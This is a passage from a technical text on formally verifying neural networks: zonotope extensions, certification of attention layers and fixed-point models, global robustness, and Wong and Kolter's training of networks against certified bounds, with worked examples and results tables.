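The methods in the previous section tighten the bounds by relaxing neurons together or by splitting the problem. Another option is to change the zonotope itself. An ordinary zonotope is convex and symmetric, gains a generator at every unstable ReLU, and describes one run of one network. Extensions remove each of these restrictions but usually require more computation. Several come from control engineering. Albarghouthi traces the use of zonotopes in verification to Antoine Girard, who applied them in 2005 to systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches.

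### Fewer generators

In a deep network or a loop, the ReLUs can add too many generators to handle. Order reduction replaces the zonotope with one that contains it and has fewer generators. Girard's method keeps the largest generators and encloses the rest in a box. For each coordinate, it sums the absolute values of the discarded generators' entries, and the total becomes the length of a new generator along that axis.

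In the running example, the ReLU outputs r1 and r2 form a zonotope with centre (0.5, 0.5) and generators (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, -0.5), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Suppose we keep only the first generator and replace the other three with a box. Their absolute entries add up to 1 in each coordinate, so the box has generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). The separate ranges of r1 and r2 don't change, but the upper bound on o = r1 + r2 rises from 3 to 4. This is because the discarded generator (0.5, -0.5) raised one output by as much as it lowered the other, so it cancelled in the sum, while the box allows those two changes to happen independently.

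| Generators after reduction | Area | Range of r1 | Range of r1 + r2 | Range of r1 − r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 7 | [-1, 2] | [-1, 3] | [-2, 2] |
| (0.5, 0.5) and a box | 8 | [-1, 2] | [-2, 4] | [-2, 2] |
| (0.5, -0.5) and a box | 8 | [-1, 2] | [-1, 3] | [-3, 3] |
| a box only | 9 | [-1, 2] | [-2, 4] | [-3, 3] |
| (1, 1) and (1, -1) | 8 | [-1.5, 2.5] | [-1, 3] | [-2, 2] |

The two diagonal generators are equally long, so their length is no reason to keep one over the other. Which one is better to keep depends only on the later layers.

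The new generators don't have to be parallel to the axes. For the last row, we write every old generator as a combination of (1, 1) and (1, -1). For example, (0.5, 0) is 0.25·(1, 1) + 0.25·(1, -1). The absolute coefficients add up to 1 for each direction, so these two directions can serve as the new generators without stretching. The sum and difference of the two coordinates keep their ranges, but the range of each coordinate gets wider.

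### Constraints on the noise symbols

A constrained zonotope can represent the right half of the diamond, which an ordinary zonotope cannot, by adding linear equations that the noise symbols must satisfy:

Z = { c + G·e : every entry of e lies in [-1, 1], and A·e = d }

For the half-diamond, we keep p1 = e1 + e2 and p2 = e1 − e2 and add the equation e1 + e2 = 1 + e3. The new symbol e3 appears only in this equation, which restricts p1 to [0, 2]. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) uses inequalities instead, and the equivalent one here is e1 + e2 ≥ 0. Constrained zonotopes can represent any bounded convex set with flat faces, including every intersection of two zonotopes.

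An affine layer changes c and G as before and leaves the constraints alone. At an unstable ReLU, we can keep DeepZ's formula and add the two lower sides of the triangle as constraints. The first ReLU in the example has the form r1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e3, so r1 ≥ 0 and r1 ≥ p1 become

e1 + e2 + e3 ≥ −1 and e1 + e2 − e3 ≤ 1

With the matching constraints for the second ReLU, o ranges over [0, 3], as in the triangle linear program. The set is Wong and Kolter's outer polytope, written in noise symbols. This form takes as much work to use as the original, because finding a range requires a linear program instead of a sum of absolute values, and every unstable ReLU adds two more constraints.

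Linear constraints still can't describe a Euclidean ball exactly. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced the multi-norm zonotope, which can. Some of its symbols share a limit on their Euclidean length or on the sum of their absolute values, while the rest range over [-1, 1] as usual. To find a variable's range, we take the dual norm of the first group's coefficients and sum the absolute values of the second group's.

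Take the example with inputs from the disc of radius 1. Both pre-activations range over [-√2, √2], and DeepZ's ReLU formula gives

o = x1 + √2/2 + (√2/4)·(e3 + e4)

The upper bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which matches the dual network's bound and improves on the ordinary zonotope's 3.

### Using a failed proof to shrink the input set

Koller and colleagues instead use constraints to narrow the set of inputs after a failed proof. The input and output zonotopes share noise symbols, so a constraint on the output also constrains the inputs. The verifier can then discard all inputs except those that might still violate the property.

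Suppose the outputs that would break the claim satisfy w·y ≤ t. In the affine form of w·y, separate the symbols that came from the input from those that the ReLUs added. The added symbols can lower w·y by at most the sum of their absolute coefficients. An input can therefore break the claim only if

(centre of w·y) + (terms in the input symbols) ≤ t + (sum of the absolute coefficients of the added symbols)

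The verifier adds this inequality to the input set, computes tighter bounds for the smaller set, and repeats the process.

In the running example, this proves both test claims without splitting anything. The zonotope gives o = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4, and the last two terms add at most 1. An output above 2.5 therefore requires x1 > 0.5. For x1 in [0.5, 1], both pre-activations range over [-0.5, 2], so the ReLU slope is 0.8 and

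o = 0.4 + 1.6·x1 + 0.2·e3 + 0.2·e4 ≤ 2.4

No input can therefore produce an output above 2.5. The same method proves the second claim. An output below -0.5 requires x1 < -0.5, but the new lower bound on that part of the square is -0.4. Repeating the refinement proves any upper limit above the true maximum of 2. A limit of 2.2, for example, takes three refinements.

The bound of 2.4 on o covers only the inputs that the first pass did not rule out, not the whole ball. For all other inputs, the first pass already showed that o is at most 2.5.

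Larger networks still need branch and bound, but with fewer subproblems. Koller and colleagues added the refinement to CORA and tested it on benchmarks from the 2024 verification competition. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the average number of subproblems fell from 1,611 to 652, and the longest run from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds. On a sentence-classification benchmark, the average fell from 4,402 to 1,529, and the share of solved problems rose from 80.8% to 89.2%. An iteration could take up to about two and a half times as long as before. α,β-CROWN had solved every problem in both benchmarks at the competition, though on better hardware than the laptop that ran CORA.

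The same step can find the inputs for which a network's output might equal a chosen value. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses it to enclose the boundary where a network's output is zero.

### Products of noise symbols

A constrained zonotope is still convex. Polynomial zonotopes can be curved, because their forms may contain powers and products of noise symbols. For instance, x = e1 and y = e1² describe a piece of a parabola. Each product has a generator, and the definition usually adds ordinary generators whose symbols appear nowhere else:

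Z = { c + Σᵢ (product of powers of the shared symbols)ᵢ · Gᵢ + Σⱼ hⱼ·Hⱼ }

Every symbol ranges over [-1, 1]. Sums and products of polynomials are polynomials, so these sets can represent the results of additions, multiplications and affine layers exactly.

An unstable ReLU still causes an error. A polynomial that is zero for every negative input is zero everywhere, so no polynomial can follow the ReLU's bend exactly. But a quadratic comes closer than a straight line. For a pre-activation p in [-2, 2],

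ReLU(p) = 0.125 + 0.5·p + 0.25·p² + 0.125·e_new

for some value of e_new in [-1, 1]. The largest error is 0.125, compared with 0.5 for DeepZ's parallelogram. Adding the two ReLUs of the example gives

o = 0.25 + e1 + 0.5·e1² + 0.5·e2² + 0.125·e3 + 0.125·e4

The products e1·e2 have cancelled, and the exact range of this expression is [-0.5, 2.5], which is enough to prove that o is at least -0.5 and at most 2.5. The guaranteed margin is exactly 0 for both claims, so a tie between the two classes remains possible.

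Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) applied polynomial zonotopes to neural networks in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*. They argue that convex enclosures are often too loose because a network's outputs usually form a complicated shape.

Finding the range of a polynomial is harder than finding the range of an affine form. If we bound each term of o separately, the bound allows e1 to be -1 while e1² is 0, so the lower bound drops to -1. The number of terms also grows quickly. Squaring an affine form with 784 symbols can produce 307,720 different products, so a verifier soon has to apply order reduction.

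For smooth functions, the choice of polynomial also matters. A Taylor polynomial matches the function around a single point, while a Chebyshev polynomial approximates it over the whole interval. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, compared the two on the function 1/(1 + 25x²) over [-1, 1], using polynomials of degree 10. The Taylor enclosure was about 3 × 10⁷ times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure was 1.3 times as wide. Raising the degree makes the Taylor enclosure even wider. Similarly, the Taylor series of the standard sigmoid around 0 converges only for inputs between -π and π.

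Polynomial zonotopes are particularly useful when the weights themselves are uncertain, because a layer then multiplies one uncertain quantity by another. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) applied them to analog neural networks, whose neurons are physical circuits. Small manufacturing differences change every weight, but two transistor parameters account for most of the change. The team wrote each weight as a cubic polynomial in these two parameters, plus a small error term.

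For a convolutional MNIST network, 1,000 circuit simulations took 84,409 seconds per image, almost a day. The polynomial zonotope took 3.37 seconds, after a one-time set-up of 12 minutes, and enclosed 99.51% of the simulated outputs. The fitted model leaves out the rest, so the guarantee covers the model rather than every chip. The verified accuracy depends strongly on how much variation the model includes. The network classified 93% of the images correctly without variation. With variations of up to one standard deviation, 81% were provably correct, and 28% with up to three.

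### Attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply uncertain quantities, and an ordinary zonotope can't represent the products exactly. An attention layer computes a query vector and a key vector for each token (a word or part of a word). It multiplies one token's query by another's key to get a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is a weighted average of further vectors, one per token.

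Bonaert and colleagues enclosed both the products and the softmax in multi-norm zonotopes. Their verifier, DeepT, certified radii that were on average 28 times as large as those certified by the best earlier method. It also certified transformers against attacks that can replace every word in a long text with a synonym.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines polynomials and constraints. The polynomials represent the products of queries and keys exactly if the input to the layer is exact, and a constraint makes the softmax weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. From the ranges alone, the second weight could equal the first. But the first and third weights total at least 0.7, so the constraint limits the second to at most 0.3. The first token therefore always gets at least 0.2 more attention than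 the second.

They tested how often the token with the most attention provably stays the same when an attacker may change each entry of the input vectors by up to 0.001. The network was the small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The last column gives the share of cases in which sampling and attacks failed to change the most-attended token:

| Layer | Polynomial method | Intervals | CROWN | Unchanged under attack |
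|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70.2% | 52.3% | 43.5% | 72.7% |
| Second | 47.9% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 78.1% |

The polynomial method's first-layer result is proven and close to the upper limit. The second-layer result is weaker evidence because it relies on an error estimated from samples, which is not a guaranteed bound. To avoid carrying millions of products forward, the method approximates the first layer by a linear function, then multiplies the sampled estimate of the remaining error by a safety factor. Zhang and colleagues found no counterexample in 450 checks of their deeper and whole-network results. They also give a formula for a rigorous but looser bound.

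### Networks defined by a fixed point

Some networks apply the same layer repeatedly until its output stops changing. Monotone operator deep equilibrium models, or monDEQs, are built so that each input has exactly one such stable output, called a fixed point. A verifier can't unroll the loop, because the number of iterations varies. Program analysis normally handles loops with joins, but these would include all the intermediate states, although only the final one matters.

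Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, stop iterating when a new set lies inside the previous one. For example, the layer s ← ReLU(0.5·s + 0.5·x), with x in [1, 2], has its fixed point at s = x. One step from [0, 3] gives [0.5, 2.5], which lies inside [0, 3], so any run that starts in [0, 3] stays in [0.5, 2.5] after its first step. Since every run converges to its fixed point, [0.5, 2.5] must contain all the fixed points. Further steps tighten the interval towards [1, 2].

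This stopping rule requires a quick way to test whether one zonotope lies inside another. The exact test is co-NP-complete, so it probably has no efficient algorithm. CH-Zonotopes are designed to make an approximate test fast. They have the form

c + A·e + diag(b)·h

where A holds the ordinary generators, and b gives each neuron a private error with its own symbol in h. The second part is a box, as in the hybrid zonotopes that Mirman and colleagues used for training.

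At an unstable ReLU, the new error μ goes into b, so A gains no column. The next affine layer spreads these single-neuron errors across many neurons, so they become ordinary generators in A. Order reduction then makes A square and invertible again.

To test inclusion, we write the inner set's generators in terms of the outer set's and add up the absolute coefficients for each outer generator. If every sum is at most 1 and the centres and boxes match, the inner set lies inside the outer one. In the last row of the order-reduction table, both sums are exactly 1, so the two diagonal generators enclose the original four. The general test also handles centres and boxes that differ. A positive result is always correct, but the test can miss some true inclusions. For p neurons and k inner generators, it takes about p²·(p + k) steps, while the earlier approximate tests take at least about p⁶.

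Inclusion may never occur by itself. If the example starts from the single point 0, the next sets are [0.5, 1] and [0.75, 1.5], and neither is contained in the one before. Müller and colleagues therefore enlarge the set before each step. Without this enlargement, the loop converged for only 50 of 100 MNIST images, and the number of certified images fell from 30 to 9.

On a monDEQ with 87 neurons, the Craft verifier certified 30 of 100 MNIST images at radius 0.05, in about 16 seconds per image. The best earlier method, based on semidefinite programming, certified 24 and took 600 seconds. At radius 0.01, the results were almost equal (99 and 98), but Craft took 1.4 seconds and the earlier method took 1,388. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 800 neurons, Craft certified 29 images at radius 2/255, close to the 32 that withstood attack.

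With the CH-Zonotope reduced to boxes alone, the loop still converged, but the verifier certified no images. Without the private errors, the verifier certified the same 30 images, but the loop converged for a much narrower range of solver settings.

### Two runs at once

All the certificates so far cover only inputs near a single input. Global robustness is a claim about every pair of nearby inputs in a large region. It can't hold everywhere, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. Athavale and colleagues therefore restrict the claim to confident predictions. The asymmetric version requires every input within ε of a confidently classified input to get the same label. The symmetric version requires this only when both predictions are confident.

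To check this, a verifier has to follow two runs of the same network and bound the difference between them. Subtracting two separate zonotopes works badly because each run has its own ReLU errors, which don't cancel. Differential zonotopes give the difference its own affine form and carry it through the network alongside the two runs. Teuber and others introduced them to prove that two networks give equivalent outputs for the same input. In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues adapted them to two different inputs of one network.

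The two inputs need to share most of their noise, but not all of it. If an input coordinate lies in [-1, 1] and the two runs may differ by at most 0.1, the forms are

x = 0.95·e1 + 0.05·e2

x* = 0.95·e1 + 0.05·e3

x − x* = 0.05·e2 − 0.05·e3

These forms describe exactly the allowed pairs. With a single common symbol, the two inputs would always be equal, and the proof would not cover any other pair. The inputs could differ by as much as 2 if their symbols were fully separate.

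Affine layers transform the difference between the two runs exactly. At a ReLU, if the pre-activations differ by Δ, the outputs differ by an amount between 0 and Δ. If Δ ranges over [-δ, δ], one valid form for the new difference is 0.5·Δ + 0.5·δ·e_new. In the running example, Δ lies in [-0.2, 0.2] for both ReLUs, so each adds an error of at most 0.1. This gives a bound of 0.3 on the difference between the two runs' outputs, compared with a true maximum of 0.2 and a bound of 2.1 from subtracting the two DeepZ forms.

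At the output, a linear program for each pair of classes checks whether the two runs could produce different labels with high confidence. If the check is inconclusive, the verifier splits the range of a noise symbol. Splitting the input region instead would miss pairs with one input on each side of the split.

Athavale and colleagues tested their tool, TwoSafe, with a limit of two hours per problem. The networks classify particle collisions (80 ReLUs), give collision-avoidance advice to aircraft (300), and recognise human activities from 561 sensor readings (500). The table shows some of the results:

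| Network | ε | Confidence above | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | proved, 58 s |
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 38 s |
| Aircraft | 0.001 | 0.7 | proved, 6,742 s | proved, 6,355 s |
| Aircraft | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| Activities | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.4 s | proved, 11 s |
| Activities | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s |
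| Activities | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | proved, 11 s |

The previous tool for this property had handled at most 15 ReLUs. On these larger networks it ran out of time or memory, or reported false counterexamples.

The activity network is the largest of the three, and its proofs cover the whole normalised input space, whereas the aircraft proofs cover only one box within theirs. Yet at ε = 0.001 the activity proofs take only seconds. The network's training penalised large weights, which had already made other properties easier to verify. The perturbations are also very small, at 1/2,000 of each sensor's range. At ε = 0.01, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric property for this network only at a confidence threshold of 0.99.

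## Training a network against its own worst-case bound

Fast bounds often prove very little about networks trained in the ordinary way, so Wong and Kolter trained the network to improve its bounds. The dual network gives a guaranteed lower bound on every margin, and software can calculate how that bound changes with each weight, so training can raise it. The training experiments in this section date from 2018 and 2019, and later methods have achieved better results.

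### From margins to a robust loss

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss L, a number that is large when the scores fit the true label y badly. To get a robust network, we would like to lower the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation ball B around each training example:

minimise Σ max { L(f(x′), y) : x′ in B }, summed over the training examples

Finding the inner maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst input an attack finds, which may be lower than the true maximum. Wong and Kolter instead use an upper bound on the maximum, so a low enough bound proves that the network is robust on that example.

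Their Theorem 2 builds the upper bound from the margins. It requires a loss that doesn't change when we add the same constant to every score, and that never falls when a rival's score rises. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, meets both conditions. The derivation has three steps:

1. Subtract the true class's score from every score. The loss stays the same. The true class now has score 0, and each rival t has score −mₜ, where mₜ is its margin.
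2. Let Jₜ be the dual network's lower bound on mₜ. Then −mₜ ≤ −Jₜ everywhere in the ball.
3. Replace each −mₜ with −Jₜ. No rival's score falls, so the loss cannot fall either.

For cross-entropy, this gives

robust loss = log( 1 + Σₜ exp(−Jₜ) )

At ε = 0 the bounds are exact, and the robust loss equals the ordinary loss. The theorem also covers the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The certified error is the average of the robust zero-one loss over a test set.

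In the running example, take the classifier whose true class always scores 2.5 and whose rival scores o:

| Margin used | Value | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| at the centre of the ball | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| true minimum over the ball | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| dual network's bound | -0.5 | 0.97 |
| interval bound | -1.5 | 1.70 |

With several rivals, step 3 can lose precision even if every Jₜ is exact, because it assumes that all the rivals can reach their highest scores at once. Suppose the true class scores 2.5 and two rivals score p1 and p2. Each rival can reach 2, but they can't both do so at once, since p1 + p2 ≤ 2. The true worst-case loss is 0.52, while the robust loss is 0.79. This affects only the loss that training minimises, because a certificate still needs just one positive bound per rival, and here both bounds are 0.5.

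### One step of training

A single training step on the small network shows what kind of change lowers the robust loss. Both hidden neurons get an added constant b, which starts at 0, so p1 = x1 + x2 + b and p2 = x1 − x2 + b. For b between −2 and 2, the dual network's upper bound on o is 1.5·(2 + b).

The ordinary loss at the centre gives no reason to lower b, because o is 0 there for every b ≤ 0. The robust loss does. Its slope at b = 0 is about 0.93, so a gradient step of size 0.5 moves b to -0.47:

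| b | True maximum of o | Dual bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| -0.47 | 1.53 | 2.30 | 0.77 |
| -1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| -2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After one training step, the bound proves that o is at most 2.5, which no parallelogram or triangle relaxation could prove for the original network. Part of the improvement comes from a 0.47 drop in the true maximum. The rest comes from a tighter bound, because the two ReLUs moved closer to being always off.

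In the last row, setting b = -2 makes the bound perfect but the network useless, since o is 0 for every input. In a real network, these neurons must respond for other training examples, so training has to find a compromise.

### Starting with a small ball

For some random starting weights, MNIST training at ε = 0.1 never converged. Wong and Kolter solved this by raising ε in equal steps from 0.05 to 0.1 over the first 50 of the 100 epochs (passes through the training data). With this schedule, every starting point that had failed converged. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, they raised ε from 0.001 to 0.01 over the first 50 epochs.

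They do not explain why large starting values of ε fail, but one possible reason is that relaxation error grows with the radius. An untrained network has many unstable ReLUs at full radius, so its bounds may be too loose to separate the classes. Training can then lower the robust loss most easily by shrinking all the weights until the network gives every input nearly the same scores. With a small ε, the robust loss is close to the ordinary loss, so the network can learn to classify before ε is increased.

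The schedule makes training curves harder to read. On SVHN, the error at the current ε rose after the first few epochs because the increasing ε made the task harder. Meanwhile, the certified test error fell. Wong and Kolter always measured it at the final ε of 0.01.

### What the certificate promises at test time

A verifier has to compute the bounds again for each new input, because training on the robust loss doesn't guarantee that the input is safe. If the true label is known and all the bounds are positive, no input in the ball gets a wrong label. Wong and Kolter call the share of examples without such a proof the robust error, which is the certified error of the earlier sections.

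The same calculation can detect attacks when the network is in use and the true label is unknown. The detector computes the margins for the label the network predicts and raises an alarm unless every bound is positive. This catches every attack that moves a correctly classified input by at most ε to a point x with a different predicted label. Because the original input lies within ε of x, the network's prediction is not constant on the ball around x, so a sound method cannot certify x.

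So the detector has no false negatives, provided the attacker stays within ε and the network was right about the original. It does raise false alarms, which may happen because a natural input lies close to a decision boundary or because the bound is too loose. An attacker who cannot change the label may still trigger an alarm by pushing an ordinary image towards a boundary.

The published error rates bound how often the detector raises false alarms on clean test images. Wong and Kolter's robust MNIST network has a clean error of 1.80% and a certified error of 5.82%. It therefore classifies 4.02% of images correctly but without a certificate, and all of these raise alarms. Misclassified images may raise alarms too, so the total is between 4.02% and 5.82%. On SVHN, the same calculation gives between 20% and 41%, which would make the detector hard to use. An ordinary MNIST network gets no certificates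 for correctly classified images, so its detector would raise an alarm on almost every image.

As with any certificate, the network may still mislabel an input that the detector doesn't flag, and the detector doesn't rule out changes larger than the ball allows. Wong and Kolter mention manufactured glasses that fooled face-recognition software, and rotations and shifts that fooled image classifiers. They name scale and attacks outside the ball as the two main problems left to solve.

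### The first results

Wong and Kolter first scattered 12 points over a unit square, at least 0.16 apart in ℓ∞ distance, and gave them random labels. Balls of radius 0.08 around the points don't overlap, so a classifier can be right on all of them. Ordinary training produced a boundary that cut through some of the balls. Robust training produced a network, with four hidden layers of 100 neurons, that was certifiably correct on all 12 balls.

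They then trained networks on four standard datasets, three of images and one of smartphone sensor readings from people doing activities such as walking and sitting. One of the image datasets, Fashion-MNIST, contains small pictures of clothing. Each image network had two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 neurons, while the activity network had a single hidden layer of 500.

| Dataset | ε | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD attack | Certified error |
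|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | robust | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | robust | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Activities | 0.05 | ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| Activities | 0.05 | robust | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
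| SVHN | 0.01 | robust | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

(For SVHN, the paper's text gives a certified error of 42.09% and a PGD error of 34.52%, slightly worse than its table.)

The true worst-case error lies between the values in the last two columns, which differ by only 1.7 percentage points for the robust MNIST network and 0.4 for the activity network. In every robust row, the certified error, which covers all attacks, is far below the error that PGD alone causes after ordinary training.

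Robust training also increased the largest certifiable radius for correctly classified MNIST images, typically from around 0.007 with ordinary training to around 0.1. It rewarded larger radii only up to the ε used in training.

The only earlier guarantee for MNIST at this radius was a certified error of 35%, which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang obtained with a semidefinite relaxation limited to two-layer networks. Wong and Kolter did better partly because their method allowed a deeper convolutional network. On the smaller networks that the semidefinite method could handle, their certified error was still lower, but their clean error was higher.

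Training against the bound lowered clean accuracy by less than a percentage point on MNIST, but it more than doubled the clean error on Fashion-MNIST. Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics card and between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training.

### How training tightens the bound

The constant b in the small network tightened the bound by making ReLUs more stable. The same effect appears on a larger scale in the trained MNIST network, where only a small share of the ReLUs in each layer were unstable. In the first hidden layer, more than half were always off on average. In the second, more were always on than always off, and in the third, about 90% were always off.

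The activity network is a cleaner test because Wong and Kolter retrained it at different radii. The attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

| ε | Certified error | Error under FGSM | Gap (percentage points) | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22.80% | 22.20% | 0.60 | 9.20% |
| 0.1 | 37.09% | 36.62% | 0.47 | 15.74% |
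| 0.25 | 64.47% | 64.24% | 0.23 | 47.66% |
| 0.5 | 67.86% | 67.32% | 0.54 | 47.08% |
| 1 | 81.80% | 81.80% | 0 | 81.80% |

On random networks, the outer polytope became much too large as ε grew. Here, the certified error stays within 0.6 percentage points of what a simple attack achieves, even when ε rises twentyfold. (The first row differs a little from the main results, where the same radius gave 21.90%.)

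A network with a tight bound can still be a poor classifier. In the last row all three errors are equal, as they would be if the network gave every input the same label, which would make it perfectly robust but nearly useless. This network also has only one hidden layer, so its ℓ and u are exact, and the table doesn't show how well training controls errors that build up over many layers.

### Skip connections and other layers

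The original method handled only plain feedforward networks. Wong and colleagues extended it to other kinds of network by rebuilding the dual network from modules. Each module needs a rule for passing ν backwards and an upper limit on how much its operation can lower the bound.

When a skip connection feeds a layer's output v into two branches, the ν that reaches v in the backward pass is the sum of what comes back along both. In the earlier example, one branch passes v along unchanged and the other multiplies it by -0.9, so the backward pass gives ν − 0.9·ν = 0.1·ν. The two effects mostly cancel before the absolute value is taken, as they do in a zonotope.

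Batch normalisation, a common aid to training, fits this method less well. It rescales each neuron using the neuron's average and spread over a small batch of examples. At test time both are fixed, so the operation is affine and the bound handles it exactly. During training they depend on the whole batch, which the theory doesn't cover, so Wong and colleagues treat them as constants. They found that batch normalisation can help training converge but worsens the bound. It tends to centre pre-activations around zero, where ReLUs are most likely to be unstable.

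### Estimating the bound with random vectors

The bound was also too slow to compute for larger networks, because it required sending a separate vector through the network for each input coordinate and each unstable ReLU. Wong and colleagues instead estimate the bound's sums of absolute values from a small number of random vectors.

The method uses the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. If R₁, …, Rₙ are independent standard Cauchy variables, the sum a₁R₁ + … + aₙRₙ has the same distribution as a standard Cauchy variable multiplied by |a₁| + … + |aₙ|. The absolute value of a standard Cauchy variable has a median of 1, so we can estimate |a₁| + … + |aₙ| by drawing R₁, …, Rₙ several times and taking the median of the sums' absolute values.

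For the input term, the numbers aᵢ are the entries of ν̂₁. Since the dual network is linear once α is fixed, sending a random vector through it produces the weighted sums for all the neurons of a layer at once, without computing each aᵢ individually. With r random vectors, this term takes r passes for an MNIST image instead of 784.

The ReLU term, Σ ℓⱼ·[νⱼ]₊, contains positive parts rather than absolute values. But [ν]₊ = (|ν| + ν)/2, and ℓⱼ is negative for every unstable ReLU, so

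Σ ℓⱼ·[νⱼ]₊ = ½·( −Σ |ℓⱼνⱼ| + Σ ℓⱼνⱼ )

where all the sums run over the unstable ReLUs. Now set dⱼ = ℓⱼ if ReLU j is unstable and dⱼ = 0 if it is stable. Both sums can then run over the whole layer:

Σ ℓⱼ·[νⱼ]₊ ≈ ½·( −median |Σ dⱼνⱼRⱼ| + Σ dⱼνⱼ )

The median is over the r random draws. The last sum has no absolute values, so one extra vector gives it exactly.

The theorem in Wong and colleagues gives different values for d: u/(u − ℓ) for stable ReLUs and 0 for unstable ones. That must be a mistake, since it removes the unstable ReLUs from a sum that is meant to cover them. The proof in their appendix uses ℓ for the unstable ReLUs, and the running example confirms that this is correct. For the upper bound on o, both ReLUs have ℓ = −2 and ν = 0.5, so the correct formula (with exact sums) gives ½·(−2 − 2) = −2, which matches the ReLU term found earlier. The printed values would give 0.

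In zonotope terms, ½ℓⱼνⱼ is the coefficient of ReLU j's noise symbol, so the random vectors can be used to estimate the sum of the coefficients' absolute values without storing each generator separately.

With r fixed, computation grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of hidden neurons. In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact calculation ran out of memory at about 50,000 hidden neurons, while the random version handled 4.2 million in under a second. On the MNIST network from the first paper, ten random vectors gave about the same test error as exact training. An epoch took less than a minute and used under 700 MB of memory, whereas the original method had needed hours of training and gigabytes of memory.

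### Estimates for training, exact bounds for proof

An estimate can be too low, in which case a certificate based on it proves nothing. Wong and colleagues used 50 random vectors in most experiments, which gives the estimated sum a standard deviation of about 22% of its true value. This is acceptable during training because the errors vary from step to step and largely average out. For the final measurement, they propose computing the exact bound, which takes much less memory than it would in training because testing doesn't require storing gradients. *MixTrain* (2018) likewise requires sound bounds over the whole dataset only to measure the finished network.

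If even one exact calculation is too large, a different estimator can give a bound that holds with high probability. Wong and colleagues calculate what this requires for their MNIST network, which has 6,572 sums to estimate. To make all the estimates valid with 99% probability, they estimate each sum ten times, using 200 random vectors each time, and divide the largest result by 0.78. That is 2,000 vectors for an input with only 784 coordinates, so the method makes sense only for much larger inputs. The resulting certificate is also weaker than an exact one because it has a small chance of being false.

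### Larger networks and CIFAR-10

These changes made training on CIFAR-10 possible. Below, "Small" is the architecture from the first paper, "Large" has four convolutional layers and two hidden layers of 512 neurons, and "ResNet" is a residual network with about 107,000 hidden neurons on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | ε | Network | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Small, exact training | 1.26% | 4.48% |
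| MNIST | 0.1 | Small | 1.37% | 4.99% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Large | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Small | 14.87% | 43.10% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Large | 12.61% | 45.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Small | 38.91% | 52.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | ResNet | 31.72% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Small | 72.24% | 79.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Large | 80.56% | 83.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | ResNet | 71.33% | 78.22% |

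The certified error of 46.11% at 2/255 was a large advance on the previous best of 80%. α,β-CROWN left 34% of images uncertified at that radius for one of the newer networks in Kaulen's benchmark. On MNIST, the small architecture's certified error fell from 5.82% to 4.48%, with exact bounds in both cases. That gain probably came from a better training schedule, since neither the architecture nor the bound had changed.

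At 8/255 the results look much worse. The ResNet misclassifies 71.33% of clean images, compared with 90% for random guessing among ten classes. The best network trained against attacks at the time did better even under attack, with an error of 53%, though it had no guarantee and a stronger attack might have raised that figure.

Wong and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the bound itself. The term ε·‖ν̂₁‖₁ penalises the absolute sizes of the combined weights between input and output, so the robust loss acts as a regulariser, favouring simpler networks more strongly as ε grows. Many filters in the trained networks had all-zero weights, which leaves much of a large network unused. This fits the results at 8/255, where the Large network has a higher error than the Small one on both measures.

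Larger networks generally did have lower certified error on MNIST at ε = 0.1. Among networks with the same structure, the error fell from 6.51% for the narrowest to 4.79% for one eight times as wide, then rose to 5.27% when the width doubled again, which the paper attributes to overfitting. Adding layers lowered the error from 5.28% to 4.20%.

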